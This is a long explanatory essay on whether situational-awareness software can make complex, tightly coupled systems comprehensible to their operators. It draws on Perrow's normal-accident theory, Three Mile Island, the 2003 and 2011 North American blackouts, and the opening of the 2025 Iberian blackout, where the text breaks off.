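# Whether AI situational-awareness tools can make complex interactions comprehensible

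## What makes a system hard to comprehend, and what a tool would have to change

Power grids, air traffic control centres and chemical plants depend on small teams who monitor them through instruments and step in when something goes wrong. A situational-awareness tool is software that helps such a team by combining measurements into a picture of the system's present condition, computing what could happen next and, in some versions, recommending an action. Grid control rooms have used such tools for decades. Newer ones add artificial intelligence, often as a learned model, which is fitted to data and serves as a fast substitute for a physics calculation.

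Supporters hope these tools will help with accidents in which several small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw and cause damage before anyone understands what is happening. Sceptics answer that each tool is itself a complicated part that can fail, mislead its users or encourage a company to operate closer to the limits. Both sides take much of their vocabulary from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999) set out a general theory of such accidents.

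### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow began from the fact that designs have flaws, equipment breaks, procedures leave things out and operators make mistakes. Engineers provide backups, which usually work because most failures happen one at a time. Problems arise when two or more failures affect each other in a way no designer planned. A system has what Perrow called interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or do not immediately understand. He treated this as a property of the whole system, so replacing a part or retraining an operator does not remove it.

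His encyclopedia entry on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, lists the features that make interactions complex. Unrelated equipment sits close together, one component serves several functions so that its failure disturbs all of them at once, there are feedback loops, and operators have to infer the condition of the process from indirect information. In a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, for example, a fault in the first stage can show up as a strange temperature in the second. On an assembly line, a breakdown has obvious effects on the stations next to it, and Perrow called such interactions linear. He thought that nearly all interactions are linear even in the most complex system, so operators get almost no practice with the complex ones.

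In a tightly coupled system, there is so little time or slack between events that a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. The process cannot be delayed, its steps must come in a fixed order, and the only buffers and substitutes are the ones designers planned in advance. Perrow distinguished tight coupling from complexity because a system can have either property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so when it fails, everyone understands what is happening even if nobody can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its departments affect one another in unexpected ways, but a dean who makes a bad decision can usually reverse it.

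In a system with both properties, operators need to investigate unfamiliar interactions by comparing instruments, testing a hypothesis and asking a colleague, but tight coupling leaves them no time to do so. Perrow defined a normal accident as one that arises from the unexpected interaction of several failures in such a system. He held that these systems cannot avoid normal accidents forever. "Normal" does not refer to frequency; Perrow compared these accidents to dying, which is normal for people although each person does it only once.

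The bind is also organisational. Fast processes need central command, because only people at the top of the organisation can see the whole system and order an immediate response. Puzzling processes need people near the equipment who are free to investigate. Perrow saw no clear way for one organisation to do both without an expensive redesign. A tool that gives the control room a fuller and better-interpreted picture would therefore seem to offer a solution.

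### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from a single accident. At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Without that water, the steam generators could not carry enough heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's own cooling water grew hotter and expanded, and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened, as designed, at the top of the pressurizer, the tank that regulates this pressure. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen again and the valve should have closed, but it stuck open, and steam and water escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes.

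This valve had failed once before at Unit 2, when operators had no easy way to tell whether it was open. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) describes the cheap fix that followed. Technicians added a light to the control panel that showed which signal the controls had sent to the valve, but did not measure the valve's position. On the morning of the accident, the light showed that the controls had sent the signal to close, and the operators believed the valve was shut.

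Emergency pumps had meanwhile started, but closed valves on both of their lines kept water from the steam generators for eight minutes. The delay did little harm in itself, but it gave the crew another problem to work out. They were puzzled mainly by the pressurizer, where the water level was rising while pressure in the reactor fell, a combination that the plant's superintendent of technical support later said he had never seen. No gauge measured the water level in the core directly, so the crew relied on the level in the pressurizer, and its rise suggested that the system had too much water. Their training had warned them against letting the plant "go solid", or fill completely, because that makes the pressure hard to control. They cut the emergency injection of cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Soon the water in the reactor was boiling, and the steam pushed more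 water up into the pressurizer, which seemed to confirm that the reactor was full when it was actually draining.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage, despite the stuck valve, if the crew had left the injection running. It also found that more than 100 alarms went off early on, that the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones, and that the printer logging them fell more than an hour and a half behind. Engineers now call it an alarm flood when alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. One clue that the valve was open was the heat of the drain pipe leading from it, but the crew discounted the reading because the valve had been leaking for weeks and the pipe was always warm.

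Perrow reports that more than half the core melted. He counted four failures, three of which had happened before, and judged that the crew would have easily handled any one of them if it had happened alone. The Commission put more weight on the operators' mistakes, though it also faulted their training, the control room and the regulator. Perrow objected that the operators' actions counted as mistakes only after somebody understood the accident, and that a well-trained crew would have cut the injection at the time.

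### From measurements to advice

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call what the Three Mile Island crew lacked situational awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley defined it in 1995 as having three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) calls hers arguably the most frequently used model of situational awareness. The crew fell short on every level. They could not perceive the valve's position or the water level in the core. They could perceive the pressure and the pressurizer level, but misunderstood what the two meant together. So they did not foresee that the water would no longer cover the core.

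In a power grid, software supports each level in turn. It starts with sensors at substations, which measure voltages and power flows and send the readings to a control centre every few seconds. Some readings are wrong, some arrive late, and parts of the network have no sensors at all. A state estimator is a program that works out the most likely condition of the whole grid from these imperfect and incomplete measurements. In its standard form it searches for the set of voltages *x* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

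Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is the value that sensor should show if the grid is in state *x*, and σᵢ is the sensor's typical error. Accurate sensors therefore count for more, and a reading that fits no plausible state stands out as probably faulty. But calculating hᵢ(x) requires a correct map of the network, including which lines are in service at that moment. If the map is wrong, the program may find no solution, or find one that looks sound but does not describe the real grid.

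Contingency analysis starts from the estimated present state of the grid and computes whether losing a given line, transformer or generator would overload the remaining equipment or push voltages outside their permitted range. The program repeats this for a long list of equipment. N-1 security is the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any single element, so if the grid would not survive a particular loss, operators must act before it happens. Decision support, the last step, is software that ranks or recommends actions, such as shifting output from one generator to another, and leaves the decision to a human operator.

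The rule covers single losses partly because there are too many combinations to test. A grid of 10,000 elements has 10,000 possible single losses, about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion triples. At a thousandth of a second per case, testing the single losses takes ten seconds and testing the pairs takes almost 14 hours. Perrow noticed the same problem in the training of reactor crews, who practised for accidents with one main cause because the possible accidents with several causes were close to limitless. Normal accidents arise from combinations of failures, so one attraction of learned models is that they can be quick enough to screen many more cases than a full physics calculation could.

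Air traffic control and chemical plants use versions of the same chain. Air traffic control systems project radar tracks forward to warn of two aircraft on converging paths. Chemical plants feed temperatures and pressures into a process model, which can show a reactor drifting towards a dangerous state.

### The case for the tools

Whether people can comprehend an interaction depends partly on who they are and what instruments they have. The accident at Three Mile Island involved no unknown physics or substances. A sensor on the valve itself would have exposed the leak, and a simple program that compared the water entering the reactor with the water leaving it might have too. The President's Commission found little evidence of modern information technology in the control room, which it thought might be adequate for normal operation but was seriously deficient in an accident. Much of the necessary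 data was already at the plant. The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had installed a temporary data recorder when the plant started up and never removed it, and its record was very useful to the people who later reconstructed the accident.

More than a year before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had worked out how the pressurizer level could rise while the pressure fell, and why that would tempt operators to cut the injection. A similar event had happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In the optimists' view, then, the accident was incomprehensible to the operators because existing knowledge had not reached the control room, and software is good at getting it there.

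Nobody can list every possible accident, but safety analysis arguably doesn't need such a list. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* gives the example of ships, which carry lifeboats although no one can predict every cause of sinking. It argues that careful hazard analysis can rule out whole classes of accident without a complete list of causes. Contingency analysis already works this way. It tests the loss of a line without asking whether lightning, a tree or a clerical error would cause it, so it covers causes that nobody has thought of.

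Better tools might also loosen the coupling. A warning ten minutes before a line overloads gives the operators ten minutes of slack they did not have before. Perrow himself thought that many production processes probably started out highly complex and tightly coupled and became less so as experience and equipment improved, and he named air traffic control as an apparent example.

### The case against

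The valve light is the hardest case for optimists to explain. It was a situational-awareness tool that technicians installed after a failure so that operators would know the state of a critical part, and it worked as built. According to the President's Commission, the operators relied on it and did not heed other indications that the valve was open. Without the light, the crew might have taken the hot drain pipe more seriously.

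Perrow argued that normal accidents increase with a system's complexity, including the complexity that its safety features add. In *Normal Accidents* he drew on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who had traced failures that disable several components at once to added complexity, some of it introduced to prevent such failures. The publisher's summary of the book cites Chernobyl, where the test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. This is a weaker example, because Perrow blamed large, avoidable mistakes and did not count Chernobyl as a true system accident.

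An estimator or adviser adds interactions to the system. It reads the same sensors as the operators, over the same communication links, and depends on someone keeping its map of the system up to date. Anything that corrupts those inputs also corrupts the advice, just when the operators most need a second opinion. Operators can notice when a tool stops altogether, but a tool running on stale data can appear to be working normally.

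Learned models have the additional difficulty that they train on records of mostly ordinary operation, and dangerous interactions are by definition rare. Engineers can also simulate accidents for training, but only with the interactions they know about. Perrow wrote of accident reports that history is no guide to highly infrequent events, and the remark applies with some force to software fitted to historical records.

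Perrow gave two reasons why operators fail to comprehend an accident. They cannot see the interactions, or they see them and do not believe them. Tools are better suited to the first problem. At Three Mile Island, the operators noticed a sudden spike of pressure in the reactor building but, as one of them testified, more or less wrote it off as an instrument fault, which was a reasonable guess on a day when instruments really were failing. *Human Factors for Situation Assessment in Power Grid Operations* (Guttromson, Greitzer and colleagues, 2007) found something similar in transcripts and interviews from the North American blackout of August 2003. Operators telephoned their neighbours for information that displays could have given them, often to corroborate what they already had. The paper calls for less attention to the screen and more to why a situation made sense to the operator at the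 time. A crew with a coherent but mistaken explanation can take in a good deal of correct data without abandoning it.

Advice can also be right for one accident and wrong for a similar one. After Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox sent plants new instructions that favoured keeping the injection running. Perrow reports that within months these instructions proved dangerous at another plant and were changed back to something closer to the old version. Operators sometimes have to choose before they can tell which kind of leak they have.

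A tool removes some hidden interactions and introduces others. Which set is larger, and more dangerous, depends on the tool and the control room where it is used, so optimists and sceptics can't settle their disagreement in the abstract. Optimists can fairly say that the valve light was just a bad instrument and that the solution is a better one, but sceptics can reply that the light looked adequate to the people who approved it.

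### Prediction, explanation and time

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three benefits as one. A tool might supply a correct prediction, an explanation that an operator can follow, or time to act. The history of that one type of valve shows how easily one of these can exist without the others.

The regulator and the manufacturer both received the Tennessee Valley Authority engineer's correct prediction, but neither alerted the plants, so it did not help the crew at Three Mile Island. An alarm that put the risk of a cascade at 80 per cent without giving a reason would help an operator only a little more. The operator would have to trust it or check it, and checking would use up the time the alarm was meant to provide.

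The crew had a clear explanation, "The plant is going solid," which matched their training but was false. The true explanation came later, when it could help only other plants, in a log from the manufacturer that was accurate to a tenth of a second. Perrow saw the log as finally separating the signal from the noise of that morning.

At Davis-Besse, the same type of valve stuck open as at Three Mile Island, the pressurizer level rose as the pressure fell, and the operators also cut back the injection. But the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of its power. The crew found the trouble and closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, with no damage to the core. They had predicted the event no better than the crew at Three Mile Island and, at first, understood it no better. They succeeded because the low power, rather than any software, gave them time.

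### Five questions for any tool

Claims for and against a particular tool are easier to test when they are phrased as questions that people can answer from an accident report, a trial or an operating record.

1. Did the tool's data and model contain the interaction? The valve light fails here, because it had no information about the valve's position. A contingency analysis fails here if the dangerous combination was never on its list, however accurate its arithmetic.
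2. Did its answer come in time? The deadline is set by the system, and it includes the minutes that people need to decide and carry out a response as well as the time the computer takes.
3. Did people understand the answer and act on it? This covers advice that operators never saw, advice they saw and disbelieved, and advice they followed without being able to judge it.
4. Did the tool add a failure of its own? It may have stopped without anyone noticing, given false reassurance, or passed bad data on to other equipment. Near misses count as well as accidents.
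5. Did the operators and their company keep the gain as margin? Operating margin is the distance between how a system runs and the limit at which it would fail. A tool that reveals spare room also makes it tempting to use that room, a worry that Perrow had already raised about radar on ships. Risk compensation is the name for using up a safety improvement by taking on more risk, and where it occurs a tool can work perfectly and leave the system no safer than before.

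## Ohio 2003 and California 2011: grid tools that failed silently or went unread

Grid operators already had state estimators and contingency analysis when large blackouts hit North America on 14 August 2003 and 8 September 2011. In both cases, investigators reconstructed in great detail what each tool had computed, who had looked at the results and what the operators believed was happening.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

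The 2003 blackout began in northern Ohio a few minutes after four in the afternoon and spread across an area of about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. Some places had no power for four days, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Two organisations were responsible for monitoring the grid where the blackout started. FirstEnergy, the utility for the Cleveland and Akron area, ran its own lines from a control centre in Ohio. MISO, the regional coordinator, oversaw FirstEnergy and other companies and could warn them of trouble. Both lost important tools that afternoon, for unrelated reasons.

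MISO's problems started at about 12:15, when its state estimator produced a solution with too large an error to accept. A line belonging to another utility, Cinergy, had gone out of service, and MISO had not yet set up the automatic link that would have updated the estimator's map of the network. An analyst corrected the map by hand and had a good estimate by 13:00 and contingency analysis by 13:07. While looking for the fault, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

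MISO discovered this at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again, this time because of the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio. The line had touched a tree at 14:02 and tripped, meaning its protective switches had automatically disconnected it. It was in the area of a neighbouring coordinator, PJM, and MISO's estimator had no automatic link to it either. At 15:09 an engineer suggested that this line was the problem, but a MISO operator wrongly told him it was in service. The engineer spent about 20 minutes trying to make the estimator work on that basis before the operator telephoned PJM. The contingency analysis ran successfully at 15:41, and both programs were back in automatic operation by 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

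Losing the Stuart–Atlanta line had little electrical effect on Cleveland. Investigators modelled the afternoon with and without the line and found no change in the loading of FirstEnergy's lines. Its loss contributed to the blackout only by disabling the program that should have been checking those lines. This was interactive complexity in Perrow's sense, with a safety tool connecting two distant parts of the grid. MISO regarded both programs as still under development that summer.

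FirstEnergy's failure was harder to notice. Its control computers collected readings from substations and raised an alarm whenever a switch changed position or a measurement passed its limit. The last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The alarm software then stalled while processing an event, and new readings queued behind it until they overflowed the memory set aside for them. FirstEnergy's system had no alarm for its own failure, although alarm systems can include one. Most of the control system went on collecting accurate data and sending them to MISO and to AEP, the neighbouring utility, which therefore had better information about FirstEnergy's grid than its own operators were using.

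At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm software failed, and its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a standby server, which failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. The pens on the control room's paper charts drew flat lines at the last valid reading, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

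Each server failure automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff. They restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostic checks showed every program running, so they thought they had fixed the problem. The alarm program was running but still frozen. The staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming in, and there is no evidence that they told the operators the servers had failed.

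### Three lines and several telephone calls

Meanwhile, the grid was weakening. Eastlake 5, a generating unit on Lake Erie, had shut down at 13:31, and FirstEnergy was importing more power to replace it. At 14:27 the Star–South Canton line touched a tree, tripped and reconnected itself. At 15:05:41 the Harding–Chamberlin line hit a tree and stayed out, although it was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated power. FirstEnergy's grid then no longer had N-1 security, because losing the Hanna–Juniper line would overload another line beyond its emergency limit. Industry rules gave the company 30 minutes to restore N-1 security. Hanna–Juniper hit a tree 26 minutes later, at 15:32:03, and Star–South Canton tripped and stayed out at 15:41:35.

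FirstEnergy did not routinely run contingency analyses, and it ran none after losing Eastlake 5 or Harding–Chamberlin. MISO had a second tool that monitored selected groups of lines, but its model still had Harding–Chamberlin in service, so it predicted no overload. MISO also received a signal that the line's switches had opened. Its display showed this as a change of switch status, so an operator had to look up which line was involved. MISO learned that the line had tripped when its staff reviewed the log that evening.

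Meanwhile, people outside the control room were telephoning FirstEnergy with evidence that its screens did not show.

| Time | Caller | What the caller reported | What FirstEnergy's operators made of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP | Star–South Canton had tripped and reconnected at 14:27 | They had seen nothing at their end; they discussed it again at 14:51 and dropped it |
| 15:19 | AEP | Equipment at the substation confirmed the trip | They had no alarms, so they saw no problem |
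| About 15:35 | Perry nuclear plant | A spike on the plant's main transformer | Something was wrong, but probably on somebody else's system |
| 15:36 | MISO | Losing Hanna–Juniper would overload another line; it had already tripped | FirstEnergy later said the call led it to discover that Harding–Chamberlin was out; investigators found no record of this |
| 15:45 | Tree-trimming crew | A tree had hit the Eastlake–Juniper line; in fact it had hit Hanna–Juniper | Their screens showed power flowing on Eastlake–Juniper |
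| 15:45 | AEP | Star–South Canton was out and other lines were overloaded | They compared this with the switch positions and accepted it |
| 15:56 | PJM | The Sammis–Star line was over its emergency limit | They could not confirm it and suspected that AEP had lost equipment |

FirstEnergy's answer at 15:19 also gave AEP false reassurance. A minute later, AEP decided to treat its own substation's record of the trip as a "fluke", although a technician there had verified it.

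The first evidence that anyone in the control room understood the computer problem comes from 15:42, when an operator told the computer staff, "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers." The computer staff and some operators discussed restarting the whole system, which turned out to be the only available fix. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even fewer functions during the restart.

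### Why operators took silence as good news

Nobody can watch thousands of readings at once, so alarm software reports only the exceptions. It is mostly quiet when the grid is running normally, but it is also quiet when it has stopped working, and an operator who hears nothing cannot tell the difference. This silence misled FirstEnergy's operators. Silence is harder to question than a misleading signal, such as the light that misled the crew at Three Mile Island about a valve, because there is nothing to look at.

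An invented example shows why dismissing each caller could seem sensible. Suppose operators start with even odds that a line has tripped, and a neighbour's call raises the odds to 9 to 1. Suppose they also trust their alarms to catch all but one in a thousand real trips. They would expect silent alarms if the line were in service, but would expect them only one time in a thousand if it had tripped, so the silence reduces the odds to 9 to 1,000, or less than a 1 per cent chance. Four independent callers reporting the same trouble would raise the odds to 6,561 to 1, and silent alarms would reduce them only to about 6.6 to 1, or an 87 per cent chance that the callers were right.

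FirstEnergy's operators rarely shared what they learned from the calls. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force judged this the most critical factor in their delay. The operator responsible for voltages sat across the hall from those handling the lines, and each kept a separate handwritten log. Staff also told investigators that the alarm software had failed before, though not in this way, which gave the company reason to trust its alarms less.

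A regular signal confirming that the alarm software is still processing events would remove much of the ambiguity, but it has to test whether the software can still produce an alarm. The operators needed to know that at 15:08, and the diagnostics confirmed only that the program was running.

### What could have stopped the Ohio cascade

AEP's own contingency analysis found part of the danger. At about 15:33 it showed that losing the Sammis–Star line would overload Star–South Canton, and AEP asked PJM to arrange a 350-megawatt cut in power being traded across the region. Most such requests are for 25 to 50 megawatts, so staff spent time checking why AEP wanted so much. The cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect, and Star–South Canton was out of service within ten. AEP's prediction was correct, but investigators later calculated that the cut would have done little anyway, because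 the line was mainly carrying power to local customers.

By then the effective remedy was load shedding, which means disconnecting customers on purpose. According to the investigators' model, shedding 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load, would have averted the blackout if done before Sammis–Star tripped at 16:05:57. The model indicates that shedding 500 to 1,000 megawatts before 15:41 would have kept Sammis–Star in service, though it might not have saved Star–South Canton, which was already touching a tree.

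Operators at FirstEnergy and MISO had the authority to order load shedding, and the industry's policies made it their responsibility. It is less certain that they would have done so with working screens. FirstEnergy's operators had no simulator training, the company could disconnect few customers by remote control, and its emergency plans mostly covered power shortages, whereas the problem that day was overloaded lines. Even after they understood that the system was in trouble, at about 15:45, they did not declare an emergency or shed load. They had almost no time left after the Sammis–Star line tripped, and by 16:12 the cascade had broken the north-eastern grid into separate electrical islands.

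A contingency analysis could have shown the effects of losing the Harding–Chamberlin line, but not that FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall under several lines. Those trees made a second and third loss far more likely on a hot, still afternoon. Investigators found that FirstEnergy's tree trimming followed common industry practice, but that the practice was inadequate. The 2003 blackout is therefore an awkward example for a theory of unavoidable accidents. Some interactions that afternoon were hard to foresee, but the three lines failed because of overgrown trees, which could have been trimmed.

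### California and Arizona, 8 September 2011

The 2011 blackout developed in 11 minutes. About 2.7 million customers lost power in Southern California, Arizona and the Mexican state of Baja California, including the whole San Diego area. Utilities count each meter as one customer, so more people than that lost power.

It began when a technician at a substation of Arizona Public Service, one of the region's utilities, was taking a faulty bank of capacitors out of service. He wrote the time for step 6 of his instructions beside step 8 and continued from step 9, skipping the step that would have sent the current around the capacitors. So when he began to open a switch, electricity arced across it. At 15:27:39 the 500-kilovolt line from Hassayampa to North Gila tripped. The same line had tripped two months earlier without causing a cascade, and under the N-1 rule its loss should have been harmless.

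The line had been carrying power west towards San Diego. Most of that power moved to a northern route down the coast, and about 23 per cent flowed through the smaller networks in between. One of these belonged to the Imperial Irrigation District, a utility serving the desert valleys east of San Diego. Two of its transformers at Coachella Valley, which linked its 92-kilovolt network to the larger grid, went from 83 per cent of their normal rating to 130 per cent. Their protective relays, set to trip at 127 per cent, disconnected both within 40 seconds. A third transformer, at Ramon, tripped at 15:32:10, and voltage collapsed in the northern part of the district's network. Each loss pushed more current on to the coastal route until a protection scheme at the San Onofre nuclear plant cut that route off. San Diego lost power less than 30 seconds later.

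The cascade would have been even faster if the district had set the Ramon transformer correctly. Engineers meant it to disconnect at 120 per cent of its rating, but the district mistakenly set it to 207 per cent. This kept the transformer in service for about four extra minutes, but nobody managed to use that time.

### The answer on the unopened page

At 14:43, 44 minutes before the line tripped, the Imperial Irrigation District's contingency analysis showed that if either Coachella Valley transformer failed, the load on the other would rise to about 139 per cent of its normal rating and it would disconnect itself. The software displayed this as a colour code, without an alarm or warning, on a page that the operator had to open and was not looking at. Investigators concluded that reducing the load on the transformers at that point might have kept both in service.

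After the blackout, the district set about adding an audible alarm and told its operators to keep the results on screen at all times. But events that summer suggest that a warning alone might not have been enough. On several earlier days, the same analysis had shown that losing one transformer would overload the other, and the district had not acted in advance. It planned to wait until a transformer failed and then start nearby gas turbines, even the quickest of which needed about ten minutes. This would have left just enough time on most days, but on at least two, including 8 September, the overload would have been so large that relays would have disconnected the second transformer before anyone could respond. Investigators saw no sign that the operator would have acted beforehand if he had read the page.

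The district's planning study for 8 September had correctly shown that if both Coachella Valley transformers failed, the Ramon transformer would trip and the line connecting the district to San Diego's grid would overload. It did not show that a fault on another utility's line in Arizona could cause the whole sequence.

The warning at 14:43 did not cover that fault either. The software had tested the failure of a transformer, but instead a line in another company's network failed and overloaded both transformers at once. The sensible response to the warning would still have helped, because starting generators in the district would have taken load off the transformers in both cases. Investigators also simulated a larger change, with 600 megawatts more generation near the California end of the lost line and 600 less in Arizona. The transformers then reached about 111 per cent of their rating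 when the line tripped, safely below the setting at which they would disconnect. Contingency analysis can therefore help operators protect against an event it did not test, if that event affects a weak point already found by testing other events.

### What the neighbours could not see

The Imperial Irrigation District's model extended only one or two substations beyond the district's borders. It represented the neighbouring grids as imaginary generators at the ends of the connecting lines. The model could not predict the effects of losing the Arizona line, and the district's operators did not know at the time that the line had tripped.

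Other operators did not study the district's 92-kilovolt network, because the industry generally treated only equipment above 100 kilovolts as part of the main grid. When the Arizona line tripped, about 12 per cent of its power, or 168 megawatts, went through that network. A draft study that the Mexican utility had sponsored and shared with the district had suggested that this could happen. Arizona Public Service owned a state estimator and contingency analysis software, but neither was in operation. It relied on a manual of studies prepared in advance, which did not cover the loss of the line together with that day's generator outages.

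A third utility in the area, the federal Western Area Power Administration, lost its contingency analysis when its state estimator stopped finding a solution, more than half an hour before the line tripped, and it told nobody. The regional coordinator's software was showing that some single failures would push the utility's grid beyond its limits, but the coordinator had no reason to think the utility couldn't see this too. The coordinator's own model also wrongly gave the Coachella Valley transformers half the impedance (resistance to alternating current) that they had in its planning model, which changed their calculated loading by about 16 per cent.

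After the line tripped, the information that operators did have led them to wait. Arizona Public Service told the coordinator that it would restore the line within minutes. It could not, because the voltage cycles at the two ends had drifted too far out of step to reconnect safely, and the company's operators had no display showing this. The coordinator's operator saw the Coachella Valley transformers trip but was concentrating on when the line would come back. Alarms were arriving faster than one person could easily sort them, and the colleague who should have been studying possible next failures left that work to answer telephones. At 15:35, the California grid operator ordered a generator to start, expecting to have 30 minutes. The generator needed 20 minutes to start, but San Diego lost power about three minutes after the order.

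Three seconds after the line tripped, the load on the Coachella Valley transformers exceeded the measuring equipment's scale, and the district's readings for them stopped being accurate. Fast, precisely timed sensors across the western grid recorded the event, but they were not yet part of the control room displays. Their data was invaluable to investigators afterwards, much like that from the forgotten data recorder at Three Mile Island.

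### Lost tools and unused answers

In 2003, existing software could model the physics, and the hour between the loss of the Harding–Chamberlin line and the loss of Sammis–Star was long for a cascade. A contingency analysis run in the first 26 minutes, with an up-to-date map, would have shown that losing Hanna–Juniper would cause an overload. FirstEnergy did not run one, MISO could not, and the alarms that might have prompted FirstEnergy to do so had stopped. The failed alarm system also gave operators grounds to reject what callers told them.

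In 2011 the district's analysis software was running and gave its warning in time, but its model did not include the interaction that followed. Nobody with the power to act was looking at the results, and the district usually did not act on them until something failed. The software repeatedly found that the transformers lacked the spare capacity to survive a single failure, yet the district kept running them that way. It could have used the analysis to add operating margin, but it chose to rely on responding quickly after a failure, and its response was too slow.

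Optimists can point out that the most direct repairs were simple. FirstEnergy needed a check on its alarm software, MISO needed two automatic links, and the Imperial Irrigation District needed an audible warning and a rule about when to start its turbines. None of these repairs required predicting a new kind of accident. But adding an alarm for every result that somebody might overlook would have made things worse for a coordinator who, in 2011, already had more alarms than he could sort.

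### What the rules now require

Grid reliability rules were voluntary in 2003. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's first recommendation was to make them mandatory, with substantial penalties, and the federal energy regulator approved mandatory standards in 2007. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces them.

Several NERC standards now address what went wrong in these two blackouts. Since 2018, grid operators have had to have a monitor that notifies their staff when the alarm software fails. They must also tell their regional coordinator and affected neighbours about any unplanned loss of monitoring or analysis tools that lasts 30 minutes or more. The Western Area Power Administration gave no such notice in 2011. At least once every 30 minutes, operators must assess the grid's current state, including possible next failures. An operator whose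 own software is down can get the assessment from someone else.

The standards also require operators to monitor equipment below the usual 100-kilovolt threshold, but only if the operators have first identified it as necessary to monitor. The threshold still shapes how the industry describes its grid. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts 5,832 transformers in North America whose lower voltage is above 100 kilovolts. That count excludes transformers like those at Coachella Valley, which have 230 kilovolts on one side and 92 on the other.

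Loss of situational awareness remains a concern. NERC gives it its own section in that review, alongside equipment protection failures and human performance. Texas RE, which oversees reliability in Texas, lists "situational awareness challenges" among the key findings of its *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026). In June, the American Public Power Association (2026) reported NERC's overall judgement that the North American grid continued to perform reliably in 2025 while new risks were reducing the margin for error.

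A company that assessed its grid at 15:05 and 15:35 on 14 August 2003 would have complied with today's 30-minute rule but made no assessment between the loss of Harding–Chamberlin and the loss of Hanna–Juniper. But it would have discovered the danger half an hour before Sammis–Star tripped, when shedding load could still have stopped the cascade. The 2011 event lasted 11 minutes, so only an assessment made before the Arizona line tripped could have helped, and it would have needed a model that included both that line and the transformers at Coachella Valley.

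## Spain and Portugal 2025: a blackout in a grid that had passed its security checks

In Ohio and California, contingency analysis showed the danger, or would have if someone had run it with a correct map. In Spain on 28 April 2025, engineers checked the grid's security and saw no reason to act. At 12:33 that afternoon, mainland Spain and Portugal, where nearly 60 million people live, lost all their electricity. Spain's grid was not fully restored until four the next morning.

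ENTSO-E, the association of companies that run Europe's high-voltage grids, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, led by engineers from Austria and Hungary, whose grids the blackout did not affect. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the event as the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first ever driven by excessive voltage. The panel found no single root cause. Damian Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, called the blackout "a perfect storm of multiple factors", as Euronews (2026) reported.

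### Why the voltage on a grid rises

In a European grid, voltage and current rise and fall 50 times a second. When they do so in step, power flows steadily from generators to customers. Coils and long wires put them out of step, and some energy then moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing any work. Engineers call this flow reactive power and measure it in megavars. Motors and coils absorb it and capacitors supply it. It travels poorly over long distances, so each region has to balance its own. If a region's equipment supplies more than it absorbs, the voltage rises.

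A transmission line both supplies and absorbs reactive power. The net amount it supplies is roughly:

Q = B V² − 3 X I²

V is the line's voltage, I is its current, and B and X are fixed properties of the line that measure how much it behaves like a capacitor and like a coil, respectively. With typical values, a 100-kilometre line at 400 kilovolts supplies about 64 megavars whatever current it carries. At 1,000 amperes it also absorbs 90 megavars, so it takes 26 from the grid overall. At 500 amperes it absorbs only about 23, so it adds 41. Lightly loaded lines therefore raise the voltage. The 64 megavars would be 18 per cent higher at 435 kilovolts, because this supply grows with the square of the voltage.

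Operators can lower the voltage by disconnecting lines, by connecting shunt reactors (large coils that absorb reactive power) or by having power stations absorb more. In Spain, only nuclear, coal, gas and hydroelectric stations had to adjust their reactive power to hold a target voltage. Wind and solar plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. A plant at the strongest setting in use absorbed about 20 megavars for every 100 megawatts it generated. If its output halved, so did its absorption, even when the voltage was too high.

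Overvoltage is a voltage higher than equipment can safely withstand. Protective relays disconnect transformers and power plants before it damages them. The operating margin is the gap between the highest voltage that operators allow and the voltage at which the relays act. Portugal, like most of Europe, kept its 400-kilovolt grid below 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed 435. For a relay set at 440 kilovolts, the margin was therefore 5 kilovolts in Spain, compared with 20 in Portugal.

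### Two hours of unsteady voltage

Few of the power stations that could control voltage were running that morning. On the evening of 27 April, a generating unit in Andalusia that was due to run all the next day became unavailable, and another unit replaced it overnight. In the morning Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's grid, assessed the grid's security and concluded that the grid did not need a replacement unit for the rest of the day, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), the panel's earlier, purely factual report.

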